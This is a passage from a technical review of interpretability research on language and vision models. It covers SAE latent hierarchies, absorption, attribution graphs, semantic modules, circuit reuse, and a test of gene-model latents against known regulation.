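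They used 500,000 images to build the CLIP and DINOv2 graphs and a separate 500,000 to score them. They left out latents that were active on fewer than 20 images and top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. They also removed any latent with more than about 300 children, to exclude overly frequent latents like those that Cao and colleagues found in language models. They then removed edges that a longer path already implied. For example, if "sport" is a parent of "tennis" and "tennis" is a parent of "tennis racket", there is no direct edge from "sport" to "tennis racket".

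The threshold nearly guarantees a high score for activation implication, so a high score is not much of a finding. The threshold also excludes every child that has fully absorbed its parent's direction, so the graph contains only pairs with little ordinary absorption.

Edges can also reflect which things tend to appear together in photographs. Wittenmayer and colleagues warn that activations for whole images can link "field" and "cow" because cows so often stand in fields, so they compute activations for patches instead. Grandien and colleagues use whole images for their CLIP and DINOv2 graphs, so some of their edges may have this cause.

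### What the six designs produced

The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Level 1 is the top.

| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents with children | Average children per parent | Latents below level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
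| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 16 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The plain TopK SAE is not trained to form a hierarchy, yet about a third of its latents belong to one. Child latents are usually more specific than their parents, and siblings are similar. Most of the edges are unlikely to be due to chance, because the average latent is active on about 1% of images. An unrelated parent would therefore be active on about 1% of a child's images, not 90%. This is good evidence that general and specific latents can appear even when the SAE's design does not impose them.

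The result is not a tree, however, because some latents have more than one parent. The TopK graph has 3,011 edges leading to about 1,960 latents below the top level, so these latents have 1.5 parents on average. With nested sparsity, the average is 2.1. A design that allows each latent only one parent would lose many of these links.

Nearly all the graphs have about two levels. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, which reached five or six levels and had the most frequent refinement among the graphs built from co-activation. This is probably because some of its reconstructions allow hundreds or thousands of latents to be active, so keeping a parent inactive when a child could replace it has little benefit.

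But some of this depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 latents, roughly half the graph, have a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling, and Grandien and colleagues regard them as potentially redundant. If two latents respond to almost the same images, the more common one can easily be active on 90% of the other's images and become its parent. The specificity scores also fit this explanation, since they rise clearly from level 1 to level 2 but hardly change below that.

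The nested-dictionary design mostly learned abstract latents, and its child latents were no more likely than chance to be more specific than their parents. Its smallest dictionary had only 96 latents. If most of the 64 active latents came from this dictionary, each would have to be active on a large share of the images, which might explain why they were so abstract.

Matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions, leaving 6% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings unexplained, compared with 11% to 14% for the other designs, but its graph was empty. The algorithm tends not to choose similar latents for the same input, which is probably why no parents and children were active together often enough to be linked. A graph built with a different measure of co-activation contained about 500 latents, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of pairs. On Gemma-4, the original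 method found a single parent with its children in two of three runs and nothing in the third.

The H-SAE makes parents and children active together by design, but its score for abstractness was close to zero, meaning that the child was almost never more specific than its parent. The children probably scored as more abstract because they were incoherent, not because the hierarchy is upside down. Some parents were fairly coherent, such as one for kitchens and living rooms, but the images that most activated their children often had nothing recognizable in common. These results are a strong reason not to treat an enforced tree as evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

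Excluding the H-SAE, whose tree is fixed, the SAE designs produced graphs of 0 to 3,341 latents from the same CLIP embeddings. The size and depth of a graph therefore reflect the SAE more than CLIP. The designs differed in similar ways on DINOv2 and Gemma-4, and changing the threshold altered the size of the graphs but mostly not how the designs compared. Grandien and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is how researchers train SAEs, not the representations they train them on.

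### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but becomes weaker as the child becomes stronger.

The earlier toy example of absorption shows how this can happen. Suppose the tennis feature has direction $p$ and is always present at strength 1, while the racket feature has a perpendicular direction $c$ and varies in strength. If the racket latent's decoder vector points along $c + 0.5p$, the racket latent supplies some of the tennis direction whenever it is active, so the tennis latent has less to add.

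| Strength of the racket feature | Activation of the racket latent | Activation of the tennis latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.5 |

Activation implication is perfect over these three images, so a test based only on whether each latent is active detects no problem. Dominance is 2/3 because the tennis latent is weaker than the racket latent on the last image. The conditional correlation is −1.

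Grandien and colleagues found that the TopK SAE scored low on both dominance and conditional correlation. Both kinds of Matryoshka SAE did better on co-activation overall but still showed soft absorption. The H-SAE also showed soft absorption, although its parents are always active with their children. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every design with a graph, but each also had many parents with a negative correlation.

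A negative correlation is better evidence of soft absorption than a low one, since two features can vary independently without any fault in the SAE. But a negative correlation could also come from preprocessing, because the researchers centered and normalized the embeddings before training. If this gave every embedding the same length, a larger racket component would tend to come with a smaller tennis component, and a faithful SAE would show the same pattern. For example, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ both have length 1, but the tennis component falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as the racket component rises. A more direct test would check whether the child's decoder vector contains the parent's direction.

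Soft absorption matters for anyone who edits a model through its latents. In the example, removing the tennis latent would take away 90% of the tennis direction from the first image but only half from the last. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with more active latents and consistent parents may be more useful than a sparser one.

### How training shapes the hierarchy

Some odd groupings probably reflect what the model learned. In the nested-sparsity SAE for CLIP, a latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A billiard table looks nothing like a swimming pool, but captions use the same word for both. CLIP learns from captions, so its representations can place the two close together. The hierarchy may describe CLIP accurately, even though it would classify the objects poorly. DINOv2 learns without captions, so a similar group in a DINOv2 SAE would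 count against this explanation.

Appearance has a similar effect. A latent for birds includes angels, probably because of their wings. It also has a child for chickens, which divides into roosters, hens and eggs. Other groups have no such explanation. One parent, which an automatic method labelled "asheville", mainly responds to birds in an open sky, but its children include the moon and plants.

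Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents with a taxonomy that people had made. They trained 40 SAEs, one for each layer of a large version of DINOv2, on the vector that summarizes the whole image. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it was active and found the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. They then computed

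$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of classes that activate the latent}}{\text{number of ImageNet classes in the group}}$$

A latent in layer 24 was active on seven of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird, so its coverage was 0.119. Another measure was the number of steps in the taxonomy between the classes and the group, since a latent that responds to a single class has a coverage of 1 without representing anything general.

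In layer 24, most latents responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. In layer 36, 90 latents responded to more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 learns without labels, so these groups did not come from the taxonomy. Olson and colleagues' results show that later layers match the taxonomy better, although their discussion says that early layers do. The early layers put almost no information about the image into the summary vector.

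The 90 latents are under 1% of a dictionary of 12,288, and some of their groups are tiny, such as whales, which have only two ImageNet classes. However, a single extra class can sharply reduce coverage. If a latent responded to all 59 birds and one frog, the smallest group containing them would also include mammals and fish. The experiment shows that some latents match general categories, but it does not test whether those latents have children or are active whenever a more specific latent is.

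### Comparison with the designers' claims

The results for the H-SAE look very different from those of Muchane and colleagues, who concluded that it learns a hierarchy of meanings, but the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Muchane and colleagues claimed a moderate improvement in interpretability for the top-level latents, and their evidence for meaningful children consisted of examples. For the language model's activations, they showed only cases where the children were strongly active. Their tests therefore do not show how many children are meaningful.

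The image version also had far fewer top-level latents. It had 361, with 32 active at a time, so each was active on about 9% of images on average. One of the original H-SAEs had about 16,000, each active on about 0.2% of tokens. Sixteen children have to cover far more variety when their parent is active on 9% of inputs, which could make them incoherent. Training a larger H-SAE on images would help separate the effect of size from the effect of using images.

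*Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that nested dictionaries reduce absorption in language models, with general concepts in the smaller dictionaries and specific ones in the larger. The image results support the claim about absorption but not the division into general and specific. Wittenmayer and colleagues had more success with nested dictionaries on CLIP. People rated most of their parent-child pairs as mostly or fully related, though this doesn't test whether the parent is more general. A language model agreed with the direction of about 80% of the pairs whose concepts were consistent and related. Their study used patches instead of whole images and 12 active latents instead of 64, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

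Li and Ren present EWG-SAE as a way to resolve absorption in language models. Grandien and colleagues tested it on images and found it no better than TopK and often slightly worse, though they used seven groups of latents instead of the original five. The evidence on matching pursuit is more consistent. Cao and colleagues also found that matching pursuit reconstructed activations best in GPT-2 Small but had more absorption than TopK.

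The comparison did not include the HSAE of Luo and colleagues or the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, and their published scores are not comparable with its results. The HSAE's average coverage of 77%, for example, includes every pair in its tree, whereas the graphs for images contain only pairs that passed the 0.9 threshold. Cao and colleagues required the decoder vectors of both latents to match the child concept, a condition that is not among the seven requirements. To compare these designs fairly, researchers would have to train them on the same activations and choose pairs by the same method. Grandien and colleagues leave tests on text to future work. Their Gemma-4 results come from a language model, but only from the positions where it processes images.

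## Maps built from interventions

Co-activation, conditional dependence and the hierarchies that SAEs learn all come from recorded activations. A recording cannot show whether the model would have behaved differently if a latent had taken another value. To find out, researchers change the latent while the model runs and measure the effects. In a map built this way, an edge from A to B means changing A changes B.

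### Causal edges

Suppose latent B in layer 10 has an activation of 3 on some token, and the activation falls to 1 when a researcher ablates latent A in layer 5. The map then has an edge from A to B. If A and B are active together only because both depend on an earlier feature, ablating A leaves B at 3 and the map has no edge between them. Unlike a regression, an ablation can show that A does not affect B even if the dictionary has no latent for the common cause.

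The measured effect of ablating a latent still depends on the SAE, because ablation removes everything in the latent's decoder vector. If the latent has absorbed part of another feature, some of the effect belongs to that feature. Latents of the same SAE also cannot affect each other, so a causal map has no edges between parents and children in one layer. It can only show whether they respond to the same earlier latents or have the same downstream effects.

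### The gradient approximation

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured effects with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They chose a metric $m$, in this case the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent with activation $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

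where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the first prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the latent's activation on the second. The expression $\mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})$ means that the researchers force the latent to take this value and let the rest of the model respond. If there is no second prompt, they set the latent to zero.

The exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every latent, and thousands of latents can differ between two prompts. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the latent's activation changes, and one backward pass through the model gives it for every latent at once:

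$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

This estimate, called attribution patching, assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the old activation and the new one. It fails when the effect levels off. Suppose the metric equals the latent's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the activation is 3, setting it to zero lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

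Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. Marks and colleagues used ten points. In the example, these are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first four and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.4. The estimate is $0.4 \times (0 - 3) = -1.2$, close to the true value of −1.

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate for most latents, but it underestimated effects in the early layers of the residual stream and in the first layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Integrated gradients were significantly more accurate there, so Marks and colleagues used that method in their experiments.

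Even an exactly measured effect can mislead when latents can replace each other. Suppose two latents each have an activation of 1, and the metric is their sum, capped at 1. Ablating either latent alone leaves the metric at 1, while ablating both lowers it to zero. Scoring latents one at a time would therefore miss both.

The weight of an edge between an earlier latent $u$ and a later latent $d$ comes from the same kind of approximation:

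$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

The calculation holds everything between $u$ and $d$ fixed, so it covers only the direct path. Suppose $u$ is a latent for singular nouns that falls from 2 to 0 when "teacher" becomes "teachers", and $d$ is a latent for singular verbs. Each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ lowers the metric by 3. The weight is $-3 \times 0.5 \times (-2) = 3$, so this path makes "are" more likely. Because the weight measures the effect on the metric and not just on $d$, two strongly connected latents get no edge if their connection doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are".

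### Circuits for grammar

Marks and colleagues kept the latents and edges with the largest average effects and called the result a sparse feature circuit. They also included the SAE's reconstruction errors as nodes, because these errors carry information that the latents miss. They tested the circuits on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B and in Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

To test a circuit, the researchers set every node outside it to that node's average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In circuits made of latents, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits made of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 units, respectively, to account for half. This comparison favors the latents, since each error node contains a whole vector rather than one number. Without the error nodes for the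 residual stream, performance fell severely. The test left out the first third of each circuit, because early latents tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

The circuits show some evidence of reuse across sentence structures. In "The girls that the teacher sees have", a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Some latents detect that the subject is plural, others detect where the clause begins and ends, and later ones make the plural verb more likely. In "The secretaries near the cars have", a prepositional phrase separates the subject from its verb. The circuits for these two constructions share over 85% of their latents in both models, and they overlap less with the circuits for simpler sentences.

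However, the circuits that the researchers labelled for relative clauses, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B, account for only 21% of performance. Averaging over sentences also favors latents that matter in every sentence. A latent with an effect of 5 on one sentence in 100 has an average effect of 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for this circuit in Pythia-70M, while a latent with an effect of 0.2 on every sentence would pass. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the models share grammatical latents between the two constructions, but it leaves out latents that matter only for particular nouns.

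### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The effect of one SAE latent on another usually passes through MLPs, which are nonlinear, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. It replaces the MLP's computation, instead of describing the activations at one point as an SAE does. The connection between two latents can then be computed from the earlier one's decoder vector and the later one's encoder vector. Winnicki and colleagues used a transcoder to link the two layers of their textbook map.

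In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The original model had completed all of these test prompts correctly, but with less than 80% confidence.

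To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back and freeze two other nonlinear parts of the model at their values on that prompt. One is the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, and the other is the scaling of activations. The output then matches the original exactly, and all direct effects between latents are linear. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The input to $t$ is the sum of its edges:

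$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

If a latent has incoming edges of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.3, its input is their sum, 1.1. This exceeds a threshold of 0.8, so the latent is active. Removing the strongest edge would reduce the input to 0.1 and make the latent inactive. The resulting map is called an attribution graph, and its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs.

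An exact match on the output does not guarantee that the transcoder uses the same steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed latents in the original model and checked whether later latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results mostly agreed with the predictions in direction and pattern. The graphs show what information attention moves but not why the model attends to a given token. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects the attention pattern, which the graph treats as fixed.

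Each attribution graph describes one prompt. Connections read directly from the transcoder's weights would give a single map that applies to all prompts, but many were hard to interpret because of interference between latents. Ameisen and colleagues still used them to explain how the model adds small numbers.

### Supernodes

Attribution graphs are too large to read. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. Ameisen and colleagues therefore manually grouped latents with similar roles and drew each group as one box, usually called a supernode. In the "DAG" example, one supernode contains latents that favor saying "DAG". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to various tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

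A supernode looks like a module, but the person drawing the diagram chooses its latents. Several projects have tried to automate this choice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model descriptions of the 50 most influential latents and asks it to group them by meaning. The paper tests prompts about capitals that require an intermediate step, such as finding a state before naming its capital, and reports a supernode for that step in 97 of 100 cases. The supernodes scored as well as human-made ones on automatic measures of interpretability.

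This is good evidence that a language model can do the annotator's job, but weak evidence that the groups are real units. The instructions also forbid any group for a grammatical or structural pattern, so groups like those for possessive pronouns and forms of "to be" in the map of Gemma 2 27B could not appear.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents by how they respond to several related prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method puts a latent that consistently peaks on "Texas" in a group named "Texas", and one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" in a group named "Say (Austin)". The name "Say (Austin)" describes an effect, but the method infers it from where the latent is active.

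The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that groups latents, then tests the groups by suppressing the latents for one entity and amplifying those for another. As a control, the method changes other latents with the same total influence on the output, because changing enough influential latents may alter an answer whatever they have in common. The post reports low confidence that the method would work on long reasoning or larger models without changes.

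### Shared causes and shared effects

The difference between shared causes and shared effects mattered for a classifier that Marks and colleagues trained to tell nurses from professors. In its training data, all the nurses were women and all the professors were men. Its circuit contained latents for words about nursing and latents for female names and pronouns. Both probably made the answer "nurse" more likely, so grouping latents by their effects would combine them, while grouping by causes would keep them apart because different words activate them. Marks and colleagues needed this separation to remove the classifier's reliance on gender while keeping its use of information about professions.

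*ADAG* (2026) describes each supernode with two profiles. The attribution profile records which input tokens drive the supernode's latents, and the contribution profile records which outputs those latents promote. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Evidence of shared causes | Evidence of shared effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits (Marks and colleagues) | Edges from earlier latents, if they matter for the chosen metric | Effect on the chosen metric |
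| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Incoming edges, with attention frozen | Outgoing edges, with attention frozen |
| *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* | None beyond the latents' descriptions | None beyond the latents' descriptions |
| *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* | None, since it compares activations | An intervention after the grouping |
| *ADAG* | Attribution profile | Contribution profile |

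An attribution profile shows which words drive a latent. Two latents can depend on the same word through separate paths, so similar profiles do not establish a common cause inside the model. It is still worth measuring both what drives latents and what they affect, because groups based on upstream causes hardly matched groups based on downstream effects in the image classifiers studied by Lange and colleagues.

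### Modules for facts and words

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of latents work as units. They used three tasks in which Gemma 2 2B has to combine a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city". The model had to name the capital, currency and language of ten countries; translate 11 English words into Spanish, French and German; and transform eight verbs in five ways, such as giving a synonym or the past tense. It answered all of these correctly before any intervention.

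They found candidate groups as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt that contains three solved examples and a new question, and record the latents of an SAE at every layer.
2. Keep each latent that is among the five most active on at least one token.
3. Connect latents in adjacent layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt.
4. Remove latents that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and any latents left without an edge.
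5. Treat each connected piece of the remaining graph as a component.
6. Ablate each component and measure how much the model's prediction changes.

The edges are correlations over one short prompt, so this is a co-activation map, and the researchers then test its groups by intervention. Latents that are active on only one token can easily have a high correlation. If two latents are active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. If one of them is equally active on a second token in a 30-token prompt, the correlation falls to about 0.69 and the edge disappears. A component may therefore contain all the SAE latents that are active on one word. It may also contain the same feature many times, because many latents carry over from layer to layer.

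For most questions, only two or three components had a large effect. Deng and colleagues had to choose the right ones manually because the labels were unreliable. For example, no component from the prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. For country facts, they ablated components and selected the ones that changed the answers in the most sensible way. For the other tasks, they combined several components for each concept and relation. Different prompts often gave nearly the same components. For example, questions about China's capital and its currency gave identical components for China.

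Ablating components had interpretable effects. The model normally predicts "Beijing" for China's capital with 97% probability. Without the China component, the most likely answers were other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. Without the component for capitals, probability moved from "Beijing" to words such as "the", "China" and "Shanghai".

To change an answer completely, Deng and colleagues ablated one component and amplified another, setting the second component's latents to a proportion of their highest recorded activations. On a question about China's capital, replacing the China component with the Nigeria component changed the answer to "Abuja". Replacing the capital component with the language component changed it to "Chinese", and making both replacements changed it to "English", Nigeria's official language. The table shows how often such replacements produced the expected answer on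 question formats that the researchers had not used to find the components.

| Task | Change of concept | Change of relation | Change of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two changes failed independently, both would succeed about 89% of the time for country facts and 74% for translation. The country components therefore combine about as well as independent parts would, while the translation components interfere with each other somewhat. For verbs, changing the relation to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked, but changing it to "first letter" worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle relations such as past tense, which don't favor a fixed set of words.

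Concept components usually began in the first layer, while most relation components were in the last quarter to half of the network. Deng and colleagues call this a hierarchical organization. The hierarchy here is the order of processing, and the result does not show that the latent for a country is the child of a more general latent.

They also compared components with single latents by changing only the most influential latent for each country or fact. This succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole components. Changing one latent is therefore usually enough, although changing the whole component works more often. The gain may come from changing latents in many layers instead of one, rather than from combining different features. To separate the two explanations, researchers could change one feature's closest match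 in every layer and compare the result with that of the whole component.

Deng and colleagues also tested how specific the components are. Ablating components for country facts left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Ablating components for translation had no effect on the other two tasks but lowered accuracy to 83% on other translations. The verb components were much less specific, and ablating them lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. During these interventions, Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions, which can itself damage the output, but the 100% scores suggest that it did not do so here.

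This is the most direct evidence so far for modules of SAE latents, and it is strongest for country facts. It concerns only shared effects, because the experiment never changes an earlier latent to see whether a whole component responds. The experiment also doesn't compare the components with random groups of equally active latents on the same words. Nearly all the results come from one model, and how well the method works depends on the dictionary. In a small translation trial that used transcoders instead of SAEs, interventions succeeded only about 27% of the time.

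### How consistent and specific circuits are

If a model uses the same module whenever it performs a task, the same units should matter from one example to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, it estimates every unit's effect on the correct answer and takes the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. Units that appear in at least half of these circuits form the task's circuit. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

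A task's circuit is specific if ablating it damages that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. The specificity gap is the fall in the task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, with the gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
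|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Heads and MLPs are consistent because nearly every task needs the same ones, so they are a poor basis for separate modules. SAE latents are far more specific but vary between examples. Their reuse was 41% for addition but only 2% to 5% for logic and science questions. When the threshold for reuse rose from half of the examples to three quarters, no task exceeded 8.4%. Using SAEs with about 65,000 latents per layer instead of 16,000 made little difference on the three tasks tested, so larger dictionaries do not seem to explain the low reuse.

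SAE latents still have an advantage over neurons, because their circuits were about as specific with a tenth as many units. But the latent circuits were not completely specific. For addition and three multiple-choice tasks, ablating the task's own latents removed 55% to 100% of normal accuracy, while ablating another task's latents removed 26% to 31%.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concludes that when a model completes sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", the latents that recur across examples represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from example to example. Ablating the 256 latents that the examples had in common left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the most influential latents of each individual example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely.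 The overlap that Marks and colleagues found between two grammatical constructions could also be partly due to similar sentence structures.

These results count against a single fixed group of latents for each task, but they don't rule out modules like those of Deng and colleagues. Suppose questions about ten countries are equally common, and every circuit has five latents for the country and five for the relation "capital". Each country's latents appear in 10% of the circuits, so reuse is only 50% even though every circuit draws on the same set of modules. The low scores for logic and science questions are harder to explain this way, because nearly every influential latent would have to belong to a module that fewer than half of the examples use.

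Measuring the reuse of single latents also counts two latents as different even if they have the same causes and effects. One example might use a latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S", and another the general latent for words starting with S. Measuring the reuse of supernodes would count these as the same unit, provided that the researchers fixed the groups before looking at the new examples.

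## Tests of whether a map describes the model

Nobody knows in advance which modules a language model contains, so researchers usually judge a map by whether its groups make sense. Models of living cells allow a stricter test, because biologists have measured which genes control which others.

### A map checked against biology

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene expression data, which measure how actively a cell uses each of its genes. Each cell corresponds to a document and each gene to a token. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models and mapped the latents by co-activation.

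For Geneformer, the data came from 2,000 cells of K562, a line of human leukemia cells. Kendiukhov scored each pair of latents by PMI over about 4 million positions and kept as edges the pairs that scored above a threshold from shuffled data. The Leiden community detection algorithm then divided each layer's graph into modules, producing 141 across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12.

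Many of the modules match known biology. The six in Geneformer's first layer correspond to cell division, immune signaling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control, and the cell's internal skeleton. Kendiukhov also checked the 20 genes that most strongly activated each latent against five biological databases. About 52% of the latents in Geneformer and 31% in scGPT matched at least one entry.

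There are two ways a model could learn such groups. Genes that take part in the same process tend to be active in the same cells, so the model could group them from co-expression alone. It could also have learned which transcription factors control them. To find out whether Geneformer had learned the second kind of relation, Kendiukhov used experiments in which biologists had silenced one gene at a time in K562 cells:

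1. Choose 100 silenced genes, including 48 transcription factors whose targets appear in TRRUST, a database of which factors control which genes.
2. For each silenced gene, run 20 of the altered cells through Geneformer and record the SAE's latents at layer 11.
3. Find the latents whose activations differ significantly from those in normal cells, with an effect size above 0.5.
4. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of any responding latent include more of the factor's known targets than chance predicts.

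Silencing a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases, and 2.5 latents on average. But silencing a transcription factor changed a latent that matched the factor's own targets in only 3 of the 48 cases.

K562 cells use a limited range of transcription factors, so the SAE might have lacked the right latents. Kendiukhov therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of factors that passed rose to 5 of 48 at layer 11, the best of the four layers tested, but these five included none of the original three. Kendiukhov concluded that Geneformer represents which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others, and that the limitation is in the model rather than in the SAE.

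### Other explanations for the low score

Kendiukhov's interpretation fits the results, but so do several others. Changing the SAE rules out only one of these, that its training data lacked variety. The new SAEs were the same size and had the same limit of 32 active latents, and the test used the same silenced cells and database.

The database may be a poor standard for judging the latents. TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relations, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and a factor may control different genes in K562 cells than in the cells where biologists first studied it. Researchers could check this by applying the same test to measured gene expression, without any model. If the known targets of a silenced factor barely change in these cells, we shouldn't expect any latent to detect the change.

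Few latents could have passed the test. At layer 11, Kendiukhov found 8,785 matches between latents and the biological processes in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalog of what genes do, but only 112 matches with the target sets of transcription factors. Even if each of these 112 belonged to a different latent, they would make up only 2.4% of the layer's latents. Kendiukhov also tested latents one at a time. If silencing a transcription factor changed hundreds of latents in a module by 0.1 each, the module as a whole would respond clearly, but no latent would pass the threshold of 0.5.

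The SAE could also miss regulators that the model represents. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) tested this on simulated gene counts, where the true causes are known. The simulation starts with hidden variables for core biological programs, modifies them according to batch and cell type, and then generates gene counts. Schuster trained ordinary autoencoders on the counts and then trained SAEs on their internal representations. Individual latents recovered the counts and the variables directly upstream of them almost perfectly. No single latent represented the original core programs, although a linear regression could partly recover them from the representations. The SAEs still recovered 75% to 95% of the simulated connections on average, depending on the threshold. Information about a regulator could therefore be spread across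 many latents even if no single latent represents it.

Passing the test would not be strong evidence of regulatory knowledge, either. The model receives the expression profile of the altered cell, which already includes the effects of silencing the gene. If the gene's targets become less active, latents that respond to them may change even if the model has learned nothing about what controls those targets. A better test would remove the transcription factor from a normal cell's input, leave the other genes unchanged, and check whether the latents for its targets change.

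The number of passes is also close to what chance could produce. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, 2.4 of the 48 would pass on average. The factors that passed also changed completely, which fits this explanation. The atlas is therefore good evidence that modules can match known biology without showing any reliable link to regulation, but weak evidence that Geneformer has not learned regulation.

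### Why high coverage means little

The modules include 96.0% to 99.5% of the active latents in each layer of Geneformer. This doesn't show that nearly every latent belongs to a real group, because Leiden assigns every node in a graph to some group. Coverage therefore depends mainly on how many latents have an edge. The first layer has 446,324 edges, or about 194 per latent. Even a random graph with an average of five edges per latent would leave fewer than 1% of the latents unconnected.

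Kendiukhov also found that 95% to 98.5% of the latents without a biological label share a module with labeled ones, but cautioned that this may be nearly unavoidable with so few modules. The average module has almost 600 latents, and about half of all latents have labels, so even a random division would mix labeled and unlabeled latents. When Kendiukhov grouped the unlabeled latents by their top genes instead, only 2% to 3% formed groups of their own.

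The number of modules also depends on Leiden's resolution setting, which Kendiukhov kept the same for both models. This may partly explain why the models had similar numbers of modules per layer (7.8 for Geneformer and 6.3 for scGPT) even though one dictionary was more than twice as large as the other.

Better evidence that the map describes the model would be a modularity score well above that of a matched random graph, along with modules that do not appear in a map of the gene expression data alone.

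### Networks with random weights

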